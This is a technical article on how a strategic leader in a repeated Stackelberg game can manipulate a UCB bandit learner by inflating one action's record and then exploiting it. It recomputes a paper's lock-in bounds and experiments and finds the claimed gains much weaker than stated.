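# How a strategic leader can exploit a UCB learner, and when it can steer the learner to a chosen action

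## How a UCB learner chooses, and what a leader controls

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown at the start. It is usually applied to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler pulls one of several arms each round and sees only that arm's reward. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the best average reward so far may miss a better arm that paid badly in its first few trials, but testing every arm at length wastes rounds on poor ones. UCB balances these risks by adding to each arm's average reward a bonus that is larger for arms pulled less often, then pulling the arm with the highest total.

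Most bandit theory assumes that rewards come from the environment, not from another player. If another player produces the rewards and knows the rule the learner uses to choose actions, it can influence those choices by shaping the learner's reward history. How much influence it has depends on the rule's exact formula.

### The index

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that later work takes as standard, UCB1. For each arm the learner keeps the number of pulls so far, N, and the empirical mean, which is the average of the rewards it has received from that arm. In round t the arm's UCB index is

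index = empirical mean + c · √(ln t / N)

The second term is the exploration bonus, and the number c that scales it is the exploration constant. UCB1 sets c to √2. The learner pulls the arm with the highest index. Since an arm with no pulls has an infinite bonus, the learner begins by pulling each arm once.

The bonus takes its form from a standard bound on how far an average of rewards between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean. With c = √2, the probability that the average of N rewards falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴, which is one in a hundred million by round 100. The index is therefore a deliberately optimistic estimate of what the arm might plausibly be worth, given the learner's limited data.

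For example, a learner with c = √2 might enter round 101 having pulled arm A 80 times for a mean of 0.60, and arm B 20 times for a mean of 0.40. The natural logarithm of 101 is 4.615. Arm A's bonus is √(2 × 4.615 / 80) = 0.340, so its index is 0.940. Arm B's bonus is √(2 × 4.615 / 20) = 0.679, so its index is 1.079. The learner pulls B because its index is higher, even though its mean is lower.

Suppose B gives a reward of 0.40 again. Its mean stays the same, but N is now 21, so its bonus drops to 0.664. A's bonus rises by 0.0004 because ln t has grown slightly. In general, quadrupling an arm's pull count halves its bonus, while the bonus of an arm the learner doesn't pull grows only with the square root of ln t. Between round 100 and round 10,000, it grows by a factor of 1.41.

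If B's reward stays at 0.40, the learner pulls B twelve times in a row and returns to A in round 113, when the two indices are 0.9438 and 0.9436. The indices then stay close, because the learner always pulls the arm with the higher index, which lowers that index while the other rises slightly. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (Han, Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) bases its analysis on an idealised version of this process, with no noise and continuous time, in which all arms always have exactly the same index. An arm with a lower mean must therefore have a larger bonus, which means it has been pulled fewer times.

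This balancing depends on rewards that stay near an arm's past average. If a reward exceeds the current mean by more than about half the current bonus, the mean rises by more than the bonus shrinks, and the index goes up. For arm B in round 101, that threshold is a reward of roughly 0.74, and a reward of 1 would have raised its index from 1.079 to 1.092. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) describes how, in ordinary bandit problems, UCB pulls a worse arm many times in succession after a lucky run of good rewards, whatever rewards follow. A leader can produce such a run deliberately.

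### How often the learner pulls a worse arm

Equal indices are enough to work out how many pulls a worse arm receives. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, have a short argument for this, which uses a bonus with ln T in place of ln t, where T is the total number of rounds. Let arm B trail arm A by a fixed gap g in true mean reward. When the learner pulled B for the last time, B's index was at least as high as A's. When it pulled A for the last time, the inequality ran the other way. Pull counts only go up, so both inequalities carry over, nearly unchanged, to the end of the run. If the empirical means are close to the true ones, the two together give

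c · √(ln T / N_B) ≈ c · √(ln T / N_A) + g

So the worse arm's bonus exceeds the better arm's bonus by the gap. In a long run A takes nearly all the pulls, its own bonus becomes negligible, and what remains is

N_B ≈ c² ln T / g²

Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, proved the limit for the usual rule with ln t. When c = √2, the number of pulls of a trailing arm divided by ln T tends to 2/g² with probability one. When the bonus is σ times as large, c = σ√2 and the limit is 2σ²/g², which equals c²/g². The result holds for almost any reward distribution, provided each arm's mean stays fixed and one arm is strictly best. They also found that the standard deviation of the count across runs is about 2cs√(ln T)/g², where s is the standard deviation of the trailing arm's rewards, so the learner is more predictable when the rewards are less noisy.

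The simple formula can be quite inaccurate in runs of realistic length because it leaves out the better arm's bonus. Han and colleagues include that bonus and solve for all the pull counts together, requiring them to sum to T. For two arms and a gap of 0.1, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Exploration constant c | Rounds T | Pulls of the worse arm, c² ln T / g² | Pulls with the better arm's bonus included |
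|---|---|---|---|
| √2 | 20,000 | 1,981 | 1,130 |
| √2 | 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 2,494 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 55 | 54 |

Han and colleagues showed that, for c = √2 and noise of standard deviation 1, the simple formula gives the learner's loss accurately only when the gap is much larger than √(K ln T / T), where K is the number of arms. With two arms and 20,000 rounds, that threshold is 0.03, and a gap of 0.1 is not much larger. Their simulations, with two arms and 3,000 rounds, matched the fuller calculation at every gap they tried, but matched the simple formula only at the larger gaps.

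The exploration constant affects the simple count far more than the length of the run does. Lowering the constant from √2 to 0.2 divides the count by 50, while lengthening the run from 20,000 rounds to a million raises it by less than 50%.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Bandit rules are usually judged by regret, the learner's expected shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm. Each pull of a worse arm adds that arm's gap to the regret, so a bound on pulls also bounds regret. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 pulls an arm with gap g at most 8 ln T / g² times on average, plus a constant of about 4.3. Regret therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule can do better than logarithmic growth in general. The 8 is four times the 2 in Fan and Glynn's limit because the proof treats an arm as excluded only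 once twice its bonus is below the gap, whereas in practice the learner mostly stops pulling the arm once the bonus itself has shrunk to the gap.

The theorem assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and that each pull draws from it independently. Auer and colleagues note that the theorem also holds under a weaker condition, that the expected value of an arm's next reward, given all its past rewards, is always the same number. An arm's rewards can then depend on one another in some ways, as long as their mean doesn't change.

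A player who chooses the rewards round by round can break the condition at will. The theorem then no longer guarantees the learner's performance, though the learner may still do well. Some other bandit rules do not need the condition. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, makes no statistical assumption about the process behind the rewards, but its rules are different from UCB.

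### The repeated game

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, responds. In the textbook version, the leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions. The follower observes these probabilities and plays a best response, an action that gives it the highest expected payoff against them. In security planning, a common application, a defender commits to a randomised patrol schedule, and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks a target.

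Sometimes the follower has several best responses, and the leader's payoff may depend heavily on which one it picks. The strong Stackelberg value is the most the leader can get by committing to one mixed strategy when the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the usual justification for this tie-breaking assumption is a result of von Stengel and Zamir. They showed that in almost every game the leader can get as close as it likes to the same value even if ties go against it, by shifting its probabilities slightly so that the response it wants is strictly best.

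*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a game repeated for T rounds in which the follower is a UCB learner. In each round the leader chooses a mixed strategy, the follower chooses an action, and the follower receives its expected payoff, possibly with noise added. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The follower doesn't know the payoff table, so it treats its actions as arms and picks among them by the index. The leader knows both players' payoffs and, in the main version of the model, also sees the follower's pull counts and empirical means. The index rule is deterministic, except perhaps in ties, so a leader that also knows c can compute the follower's next choice.

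### A two-by-two example

In this game from Kocabay and colleagues, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Column 1 (the target) | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader earns something only when it plays row 2 and the follower plays column 1, so column 1 is the target, the action the leader wants the follower to choose. But when the leader plays row 2, column 2 is better for the follower by 0.10. When the leader plays row 1, column 1 is much better for the follower, but the leader earns nothing. If the leader had to commit to a single row and the follower best-responded, the leader would earn 0.

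Mixing helps. Let the leader play row 2 with probability p. The follower's expected payoffs are then

column 1: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.45 = 1 − 0.55p

column 2: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.55 = 0.55p

Column 1 is a best response for the follower as long as 1 − 0.55p is at least 0.55p, which means p can be at most 10/11. The leader earns p when the follower plays column 1 and nothing when it plays column 2, so the leader wants the largest p for which column 1 is still a best response. The strong Stackelberg value is therefore 10/11, or about 0.909 per round. At that p, both columns give the follower exactly 0.5, so the leader's whole payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie.

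Bulinski and colleagues would class this commitment as unstable, because column 2 is also a best response for the follower and leaves the leader worse off. They proved that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique, and it is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is a mixture. They also warn that the usual remedy, moving only slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, still leaves the leader vulnerable to a follower that makes small mistakes.

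A UCB learner keeps making small mistakes because that is how it explores. Suppose first that the leader plays row 2 with probability 10/11 in every round, which makes the gap between the columns zero. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) proved in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that UCB splits its pulls evenly between two arms when the gap is zero or very small. The follower therefore plays column 1 half the time, and the leader averages 5/11 (about 0.45), half of what the static theory predicts.

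Now suppose the leader plays p = 0.82 instead. Column 1 is then better for the follower by 0.098. Over 20,000 rounds with c = √2, the fuller pull-count calculation gives column 2 about 1,160 pulls, and the leader averages 0.77. No other constant p does noticeably better over that many rounds. Over a million rounds, the leader can set p closer to the point where the follower is indifferent between the columns, and p = 0.88 earns about 0.86 per round. As the run grows longer, the average that a constant mixture can earn from this learner approaches 10/11 but stays below it. So 10/11 is a demanding benchmark for a leader facing a UCB follower, even if the leader isn't trying to beat it.

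As long as p stays constant, the follower faces an ordinary bandit problem. Each column has a fixed mean, so the condition of Auer and colleagues holds and the follower's regret is logarithmic. The condition fails only when the leader varies p. For instance, if the leader switches from row 1 to row 2, the mean of column 1 drops from 1 to 0.45.

### What enters the follower's record

The leader controls the index indirectly. It cannot change c or the round number, and it affects the pull counts only through the choices it induces. It sets each column's payoff in the current round, but the follower records only the payoff of the column it plays. The two payoffs always add up to 1 in this game, so the leader cannot set them separately. Column 1's payoff can range from 0.45 to 1, and column 2's from 0 to 0.55.

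In the model of Kocabay and colleagues, the leader can influence the follower's record because the follower observes only its own actions and rewards, not the leader's actions. The follower keeps one record per column, which pools the rewards from every row or mixture the leader has played. Suppose the follower has played column 1 for 100 rounds against row 1 and then for 100 rounds against row 2. Its empirical mean for column 1 is (100 × 1 + 100 × 0.45) / 200 = 0.725. Against row 2, column 1 yields 0.45 and column 2 would yield 0.55, but the mean is higher than both.

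A follower that sees the leader's action can protect itself by keeping a separate set of records for each action. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies such a follower, which applies UCB to the records for the action it has just seen. In the two-by-two game, it would hold four records instead of two. When it saw row 2, it would ignore the rewards that column 1 had earned against row 1, and it would learn to answer with column 2. Yu and Chen proved that this follower's regret, measured against the best response to each action the leader actually takes, grows only logarithmically whatever method the leader uses. Each bandit problem again has fixed means. The leader in their model plays one observable action per round, so it also cannot benefit from mixing, and in this game it would earn nothing except during the follower's mistakes. A follower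 that pools its records lacks this protection, and a leader can gain by changing its play midway.

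## A leader that builds up one action's record and then exploits it

A follower that pools its records keeps counting rewards that an action earned under conditions that no longer hold. In a June 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Kocabay and colleagues built a two-phase plan on this. In the honeypot phase, the leader makes the target action yield high rewards until its record is far better than any other action's. The trap phase begins when the leader switches to a strategy that is better for itself and worse for the follower. Lock-in lasts as long as the follower keeps choosing the target.

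They claim in their abstract that the leader's total exceeds the strong Stackelberg value, at a manipulation cost of order √(T ln T). Lock-in does occur, and its length follows from the index formula. But the lock-in comes almost entirely from the averaged record, and a short honeypot produces much less of it than they suggest.

### Two assumptions

The leader needs two strategies, one for each phase. For the honeypot phase, the targetability assumption requires a leader strategy against which the follower earns α from the target action and at most β from any other action, where β < α. For the trap phase, the exploitability assumption requires another leader strategy against which the follower earns only ρ from the target and more than ρ from at least one other action, while the leader earns L* when the follower plays the target. L* must exceed the strong Stackelberg value, V.

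A rival action must give the follower more than ρ because L* is above V. If the target were still a best response to the trap strategy, the leader could commit to that strategy and earn L*, so V would be at least L*. A leader that earns more than V is therefore always exploiting a mistake by the follower.

Kocabay and colleagues check both assumptions by solving small linear programs for each candidate target. In the two-by-two game, row 1 is the honeypot strategy, with α = 1 and β = 0. Row 2 is the trap strategy, with ρ = 0.45, a rival payoff of 0.55 and L* = 1, which is greater than V = 10/11.

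### The switch

Suppose the follower enters the honeypot phase with N₀ samples of the target, averaging m₀, and then plays the target n more times. The target's empirical mean becomes

(N₀ m₀ + n α) / (N₀ + n)

which approaches α as n grows. The leader can switch once the target's index is above every rival's. Kocabay and colleagues write this dominance condition, for a switch in round s, as

target's mean + c · √(ln s / (N₀ + n)) > B + c · √(ln s / N_min)

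where B is an upper bound on the rivals' empirical means and N_min is the pull count of the least-sampled rival.

The condition is sufficient but not, in general, necessary, though they call it both. The right-hand side adds the highest possible mean to the largest bonus, and these may belong to different rivals. With c = 0.2 in round 1,000, a rival with a mean of 0.60 over 400 pulls has an index of 0.63, and a rival with a mean of 0.10 over 4 pulls has an index of 0.36. The formula adds the first rival's mean to the second rival's bonus, so the target's index must exceed 0.86 to meet the condition, although 0.64 would be enough to win the round. The condition is necessary only if one rival has both the mean B and the lowest pull count, as when there is a single rival whose mean is known exactly.

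The proof also assumes that each rival action's record stays the same once the honeypot begins. This holds in the two-by-two game with c = 0.2. The follower tries column 2 once at the start, against row 1, and receives 0. Column 2's index is then 0.2 · √(ln t), which stays below column 1's mean of 1 for about 72 billion rounds.

With UCB1's c = √2, column 2's record does not stay frozen during the honeypot. The follower keeps returning to column 2 and has sampled it twelve times by round 1,000, getting zero each time. This brings column 2's index down to 1.07 in round 1,001, just below column 1's, so the leader can switch. The theorem would rule out the switch if it were applied to a frozen record of one sample, because column 2's index would then be 3.72 while column 1's could not be above 1.12, and the dominance condition would fail however long the honeypot lasted.

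Kocabay and colleagues extend the condition to noisy rewards by subtracting an error margin from the target's mean and adding one to each rival's. The margin for k samples is σ · √(2 ln(4nT/δ) / k), where σ is the scale of the noise, n is here the number of follower actions, T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For a rival with one sample, the margin is very large. It is 0.55 with σ = 0.1, two actions, 20,000 rounds and δ = 5%, and the guarantee then fails after 1,001 target samples at c = 0.2. Yet the follower would leave at the switch only if its one sample of column 2 were almost five standard deviations too high.

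### The escape

After the switch, each further play of the target adds ρ to its total reward and one to its count. Let M be the target's total reward at the switch, N its pull count and τ the number of rounds played so far. The follower stays for its next choice, after q trap rounds, as long as

(M + qρ) / (N + q) + c · √(ln(τ + q + 1) / (N + q))

is greater than the highest index among the rivals. The rivals' records really are frozen here, since the follower doesn't play them before it escapes, and their indices change only through the slow growth of ln t. The proof is an induction. If the follower has chosen the target in every trap round so far, the formula gives its exact record, and comparing the indices gives its next choice. The escape comes at the first q for which the target's index is no longer the highest.

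In the two-by-two game with c = 0.2, if the honeypot lasts 1,002 rounds and the follower samples column 2 once and column 1 in the other 1,001 rounds, then M = N = 1,001, and the comparison first fails at q = 3,525. The follower plays column 1 from round 1,003 to round 4,527 and tries column 2 in round 4,528.

### What holds the follower, and what frees it

The exploration bonus mostly works against lock-in. At the switch, column 1, which the follower has sampled heavily, has a mean of 1 and a bonus of only 0.017. Column 2, which it has sampled much less, has a mean of 0 and a bonus of 0.53, and this larger bonus eventually draws the follower away from column 1. The abstract of *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, by Kocabay and colleagues, instead attributes lock-in to the manipulated history and the exploration bonus together, and the paper's title points to the bonus.

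Lock-in would last 3,287 rounds instead of 3,525 without column 1's bonus, so the learner's optimism about the target accounts for about 7% of its length. Lock-in would never end without column 2's bonus, because column 2's mean is 0 and column 1's mean can never fall below 0.45.

Changing c gives the same picture.

- With c = 0 the follower never leaves.
- With c = 0.1 it stays for more than 600 million rounds.
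- With c = 0.2 it stays for 3,525.
- With c = √2 it stays for about 70 after a honeypot of the same length, even though it has collected twelve bad samples of column 2 instead of one.

The follower in the example with c = 0.2 therefore has very little optimism. For UCB1, the chance that the bonus is too small to cover the error in an arm's average is at most 1/t⁴. With c = 0.2, this bound becomes 1/t^0.08, or 0.58 in round 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

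Learners with little optimism can get stuck on a worse action even without a leader. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence of customers who each see all earlier outcomes and choose between two products. Each customer judges a product by some number within a confidence interval around its average. If the interval's width parameter η stays fixed as the sequence grows, then with probability at least e^(−O(η)) all but a few customers choose the worse product, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. Customers who go by the average alone and pessimistic customers also fail in this way. UCB1 avoids the problem because its η grows with ln t. The paper also finds that a small fraction of optimists does much to prevent the failure. A honeypot deliberately creates what these customers get by bad luck, an unrepresentative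 record of the better option that nobody goes back to check.

The two terms also behave differently when rewards change for reasons unrelated to strategy. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) simulates UCB1 with c of about 0.71 on three arms over 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 always paid 0.5 on average and arm 2 paid 0.3. Arm 3 paid 0.4, rose to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 in round 5,000. The learner found the improvement very quickly, because it had tried arm 3 only a few times and the arm's bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to arm 1. No one was trying to exploit the learner, but the rewards followed the pattern an exploitative leader would create, with arm 3 building up a good record in rounds 3,000 to 5,000 and then paying less than arm 1.

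The leader's plan also depends on how accurately it knows c. Kocabay and colleagues show that if the leader's estimate is off by at most κ, the follower still chooses the target in round s if the target's lead exceeds κ · √(ln s) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the pull counts of the target and the least-sampled rival. In the example, this allows an error of 0.18 at the switch, and the allowed error then shrinks each round because the lead shrinks. If the true c were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the follower would leave after 1,367 trap rounds, less than half as many as the leader expected.

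### How much lock-in a honeypot buys

A simpler bound comes from ignoring the target's own bonus. Let Γ be a level that the rivals' indices don't exceed during the trap, and suppose Γ is above ρ. The target's mean stays above Γ as long as

M + qρ > Γ (N + q)

which means that lock-in lasts at least

(M − ΓN) / (Γ − ρ)

rounds. If nearly all of the target's record comes from the honeypot, M is about αN, and this becomes

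lock-in ≈ honeypot length × (α − Γ) / (Γ − ρ)

The numerator is the surplus each honeypot round adds to the record, and the denominator is the amount each trap round removes. In the example, Γ is 0.578 near the end of the trap, so the ratio is 0.422/0.128, or about 3.3. In the simulation of Garivier and Moulines, arm 1's index is roughly 0.54, so 2,000 good rounds should keep the learner from switching for about 2,000 × 0.36/0.14, or 5,100 rounds, slightly more than the 5,000 left in the run.

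Lock-in is therefore proportional to the length of the honeypot, unless Γ is very close to ρ. Kocabay and colleagues argue that the plan's gain is proportional to T if lock-in is proportional to T and the honeypot is at most of order √(T ln T). The leader can lose at most 1 per round, so this limit on the honeypot's length implies the bound on the leader's losses in their abstract. But if Γ exceeds ρ by a fixed amount, the two conditions can't both hold when T is large. For T = 200,000, √(T ln T) is about 1,560. In the two-by-two game with c = 0.2, a honeypot of that many rounds produces a lock-in of about 4,800 rounds, or 2.4% of the run. For T = 20 million, a honeypot of about 18,300 rounds produces a lock-in of roughly 31,000 rounds, or 0.15%.

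The exact escape formula gives the following results for the same game and c. The last column compares the leader's total reward up to the escape with a reward of 10/11 per round over the same rounds.

| Samples of column 1 in the honeypot | Lock-in, in rounds | Lock-in per sample | Leader's total against 10/11 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 308 | 308 | +26 |
| 20 | 451 | 23 | +22 |
| 100 | 861 | 8.6 | −14 |
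| 1,001 | 3,525 | 3.5 | −590 |
| 10,000 | 19,306 | 1.9 | −7,337 |

In the table's first row, the leader barely builds up column 1's record. It plays row 1 for the two opening rounds, in which the follower tries each column once, and then switches. The follower stays on column 1 for 308 rounds because its only sample of column 2 was a 0, and a bonus of 0.2 · √(ln t) takes about 300 rounds to make up for that. If the leader promotes column 1 for another 1,000 rounds before switching, the follower stays about 3,200 rounds longer, but the leader gains less from the longer stay than it loses during the extra promotion.

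### When the plan pays

Kocabay and colleagues compare the plan with earning V in every round. If H is the least the leader earns in any honeypot round, the plan comes out ahead when

lock-in × (L* − V) > honeypot length × (V − H)

In the two-by-two game, L* − V is 1/11 and V − H is 10/11, so lock-in has to last more than ten times as long as the honeypot. In the example with 1,001 samples, it lasts only 3.5 times as long.

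Column 1's record also shows why the test is so hard to pass in this game. If the leader has played row 2 in a share p of the rounds in which the follower chose column 1, the leader's average payoff in those rounds is p and column 1's record is 1 − 0.55p. The leader's average therefore exceeds 10/11 only if that record falls below 0.5 while the follower is still choosing column 1. But with one sample of 0, column 2's index passes 0.5 in about round 518, and soon after that the follower stops choosing column 1 if its record is that low. The plan can therefore beat 10/11 only in short runs. The surplus disappears once the honeypot is longer than about 70 rounds, and it never exceeds about 26 in total.

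The leader does better in other games, mainly those in which it loses little by using the honeypot. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gave an earlier build-up-then-exploit plan with this property. The learner in its game has three actions. For the first half of the run, the leader plays a row against which Left gives the learner slightly more than 0, Right gives 0 and Mid gives −1. The leader earns about 0 per round, and the strong Stackelberg value is also 0, so it loses almost nothing during the build-up. It then switches to a row against which Left gives the learner −1, Right gives 0 and Mid gives 1. Left loses its small lead almost at once. Mid is now the best choice, but its total is −T/2 and takes the whole second half to return to 0. In the meantime the learner plays Right, which gives the leader 2 per round and about T overall.

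The leader lowers Mid's record during the first half of the run, and the resulting lock-in lasts for the second half. The build-up has to be this long because Deng and colleagues consider "mean-based" learners, which compare what each action would have earned over all rounds so far, whether or not they played it. Mid's record therefore rises in every round of the second half. A UCB follower would miss that recovery because it records only the rewards of actions it plays. Deng and colleagues also proved that no leader can beat V by an amount proportional to T against a learner that has only two actions and whose average regret vanishes whatever the leader does. The follower in the two-by-two game has two actions, so a leader could gain that much there only because UCB doesn't guarantee vanishing regret when rewards shift.

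A simple two-phase plan is generally not the best one, and the best one may be too hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the optimum against mean-based learners. In the games used for the proof, the leader has to build up an action's record before it can exploit it. The theorem doesn't cover a UCB follower, because it assumes learners who see the payoff of every action in every round.

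The profit condition also assumes that, after the escape, the leader returns to its best commitment and earns the full V in every remaining round. Kocabay and colleagues acknowledge that a leader that stays with the trap strategy instead can lose everything it gained. But returning to the commitment doesn't guarantee V. In the two-by-two game the columns tie there, and a UCB learner with records unaffected by a trap leaves the leader with only 5/11. After a trap, column 1 still has a mean of 0.57 over some 4,500 samples, which biases the follower towards it for a long time, though it continues to explore column 2. The leader earns something between 5/11 and 10/11. Measured runs confirm that, over many rounds, this shortfall affects the leader's total payoff far more than the few thousand rounds of honeypot and trap.

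Deng and colleagues break the tie by shifting the commitment slightly in the target's favour. They prove that if the learner has a regret guarantee that holds against any opponent, the leader then earns at least V − ε per round in the long run, for any ε > 0 it chooses.

### Lock-in to the end of the run

The ratio formula applies only while Γ is above ρ. If the rivals' indices stay below ρ until round T, the target's mean never falls to their level and the follower never leaves. For a rival whose bad samples average b, with b below ρ, it is enough that

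b + c · √(ln T / k) < ρ, or k > c² ln T / (ρ − b)²

where k is the number of bad samples. This has the same form as the count of how often a UCB learner samples a worse arm. In the two-by-two game with c = 0.2, two zeros for column 2 hold the follower for 20,000 rounds and three hold it for a million. With c = √2 it takes 98 and 137.

A number of samples proportional to ln T is thus enough to control the learner's choice for the whole run. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, found the same order of magnitude for an adversary that alters rewards. They studied active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB that permanently discards an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Corrupting about the first ln T steps can make that learner discard the best arm. They attribute this weakness to such learners basing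 most of their decisions on a short initial phase of exploration. UCB never permanently discards an arm, so the number of bad samples needed to keep a UCB follower from switching depends on the horizon. Garivier and Moulines proved a related limit. Because UCB samples a worse arm only about ln T times, that arm can become the best one long before UCB detects the change, and for some timing of the change the loss is at least of order T / ln T.

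A honeypot is a poor way to collect these samples. While the target yields α and the rival yields β, the follower samples the rival at most about c² ln T / (α − β)² times. Holding the follower takes c² ln T / (ρ − β)² samples of the same quality, which is more because ρ is below α, and about five times as many in the two-by-two game. Raising α makes the follower try the rival less often, so the rival's record contains fewer bad samples when the trap begins. A leader can collect them more efficiently without a honeypot, by making the rival yield a low reward in exactly the rounds when the follower is about to explore it.

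## What the published experiments show

Kocabay and colleagues simulated the honeypot-and-trap plan in three settings. They compared the deceptive leader's total reward with that of a baseline leader that plays the static Stackelberg commitment in every round and does not account for the follower's learning. They describe the runs as diagnostics for their inequalities, not substitutes for the proofs.

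The first setting was a set of random games with ten actions for each player. The second was a set of security games, with the leader as defender and the follower as attacker. Both used 20,000 rounds, 20 random seeds and c = 2. The third was the two-by-two game, with 200,000 rounds, five seeds and c = 0.2. There the honeypot had a fixed length of 1,000 samples of column 1 after the opening one, and the leader came in two versions. One kept playing row 2 after the follower escaped, and the other reverted to the Stackelberg commitment. (They also ran this game with two other kinds of learner in the follower's place.)

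| Game | Deceptive leader | Baseline leader | Difference | Switch | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-by-ten | 2,107.27 | 9,896.70 | −7,789.43 | 34 | 36 |
| Security | 3,058.05 | 3,048.45 | +9.60 | 34 | 36 |
| Two-by-two, no reversion | 4,950.00 | 95,008.68 | −90,058.68 | 1,002 | 4,528 |
| Two-by-two, with reversion | 150,187.61 | 95,008.68 | +55,178.93 | 1,002 | 4,528 |

The follower's rewards had no noise in any of these runs. In the two-by-two game the payoffs are also fixed and the UCB rule is deterministic, so all five seeds produce the same run.

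### One round of lock-in

In the two-by-two game, lock-in lasts for the 3,525 rounds between a switch at round 1,002 and an escape at round 4,528. With a switch at round 34 and an escape at round 36, it lasts for only the one round between them.

The large exploration constant explains this. In the ten-by-ten games, 34 pulls over ten actions average three or four each. In round 35, an action with three pulls has a bonus of 2 · √(3.56 / 3) = 2.18, and a fourth pull lowers it to 1.89. The bonus is about twice the range of payoffs, and a single pull changes it by more than most differences in reward. The follower is then still mainly cycling through its actions, so no short honeypot can keep it on one of them.

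The small surplus in the security games therefore can't come from lock-in, because one round is worth at most 1 to the leader. The surplus is 0.3% of either leader's total, and Kocabay and colleagues do not report how much it varies across seeds, so it is weak evidence of any advantage.

The large loss in the random games comes from the rounds after the escape, when the leader kept playing the trap strategy. The follower chose the target in 119 of the 20,000 rounds. The deceptive leader averaged 0.11 per round and the baseline leader 0.49.

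According to Kocabay and colleagues, a negative average difference means that either one of the theorem's conditions fails in the games tested (a trap payoff above the Stackelberg value, a long enough lock-in, a limited honeypot loss), or the baseline leader doesn't earn what the theory predicts. A lock-in of one round is enough to explain the failure in the random games. The large positive result in the two-by-two game occurs because the baseline earns less than predicted.

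### Recomputing the escape

The escape at round 4,528 is easy to check by hand with the escape formula. The last two comparisons are as follows.

| Round | Column 1's total / samples | Mean | Bonus | Column 1's index | Column 2's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,527 | 2,586.80 / 4,525 | 0.57167 | 0.00863 | 0.58029 | 0.58027 |
| 4,528 | 2,587.25 / 4,526 | 0.57164 | 0.00863 | 0.58027 | 0.58028 |

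Column 2 moves ahead in round 4,528, as published.

The honeypot still influences the follower after the escape. Without reversion, the leader earned 4,950, with 3,525 coming from the lock-in and 1,425 from the follower's later returns to column 1. At the escape, column 1's mean was 0.572, and column 2 can never pay more than 0.55. The follower had recorded 0 for column 2, so its first new sample there, 0.55, sharply raised that column's index. By the index formula, the follower stayed on column 2 for about 330 rounds. It then went back to column 1, whose inflated mean took further plays to bring down. A UCB learner without that inflated record would have tried column 1 about 47 times in the whole run. Even so, the leader gained very little from these returns, less than 0.01 per round over the remaining 195,000 rounds.

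### The total against the ceiling

Kocabay and colleagues present the run with reversion as direct validation of their profit theorem, which concludes that the leader's total exceeds T times the strong Stackelberg value. For T = 200,000 rounds, that is 200,000 × 10/11, or about 181,818. The deceptive leader earned 150,187.61, about 31,600 less.

The theorem's condition fails in this run because the leader gains about 320 over the Stackelberg value from lock-in but loses about 911 on the honeypot. Kocabay and colleagues propose that a leader accept a plan only if it meets this condition. They call the two-by-two game a certified instance, but it doesn't meet the condition with a honeypot of this length.

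The gain of 55,178.93 is relative to the baseline leader, which earned 95,008.68 against the simulated follower. The baseline's earnings were little more than half of the 181,818 it earns in theory.

### Why the baseline earned so little

The published total of 95,008.68 is exactly 0.909 × 104,520, which shows that the baseline leader played row 2 with probability 0.909 (10/11 to three decimal places) and the follower answered with column 1 in 104,520 rounds, or 52.26% of them. Against this mixture, the follower's expected payoff is 0.50005 from column 1 and 0.49995 from column 2. The follower is not quite indifferent, but the 0.0001 gap is far too small to matter much in 200,000 rounds.

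How a UCB learner divides its pulls at such a small gap is known. In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, the better arm's share λ solves

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = (g/c) · √(T / ln T)

where g is the gap. With g = 0.0001, c = 0.2 and T = 200,000, the right-hand side is 0.064 and λ is 52.26%, the published share. The theorem behind the formula requires c above 1, but without noise the formula only expresses the fact that the two indices stay level, and that holds for c = 0.2 as well.

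*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that a leader can bring any no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, because the learner then faces a stationary problem and converges to its best response. The proof assumes that this best response is unique, which is not true at exactly 10/11. The best response is unique at 0.909, but the proof concerns the long run, and with a gap of 0.0001 the follower would need roughly 70 million pulls of column 2 before it mostly stopped choosing that column.

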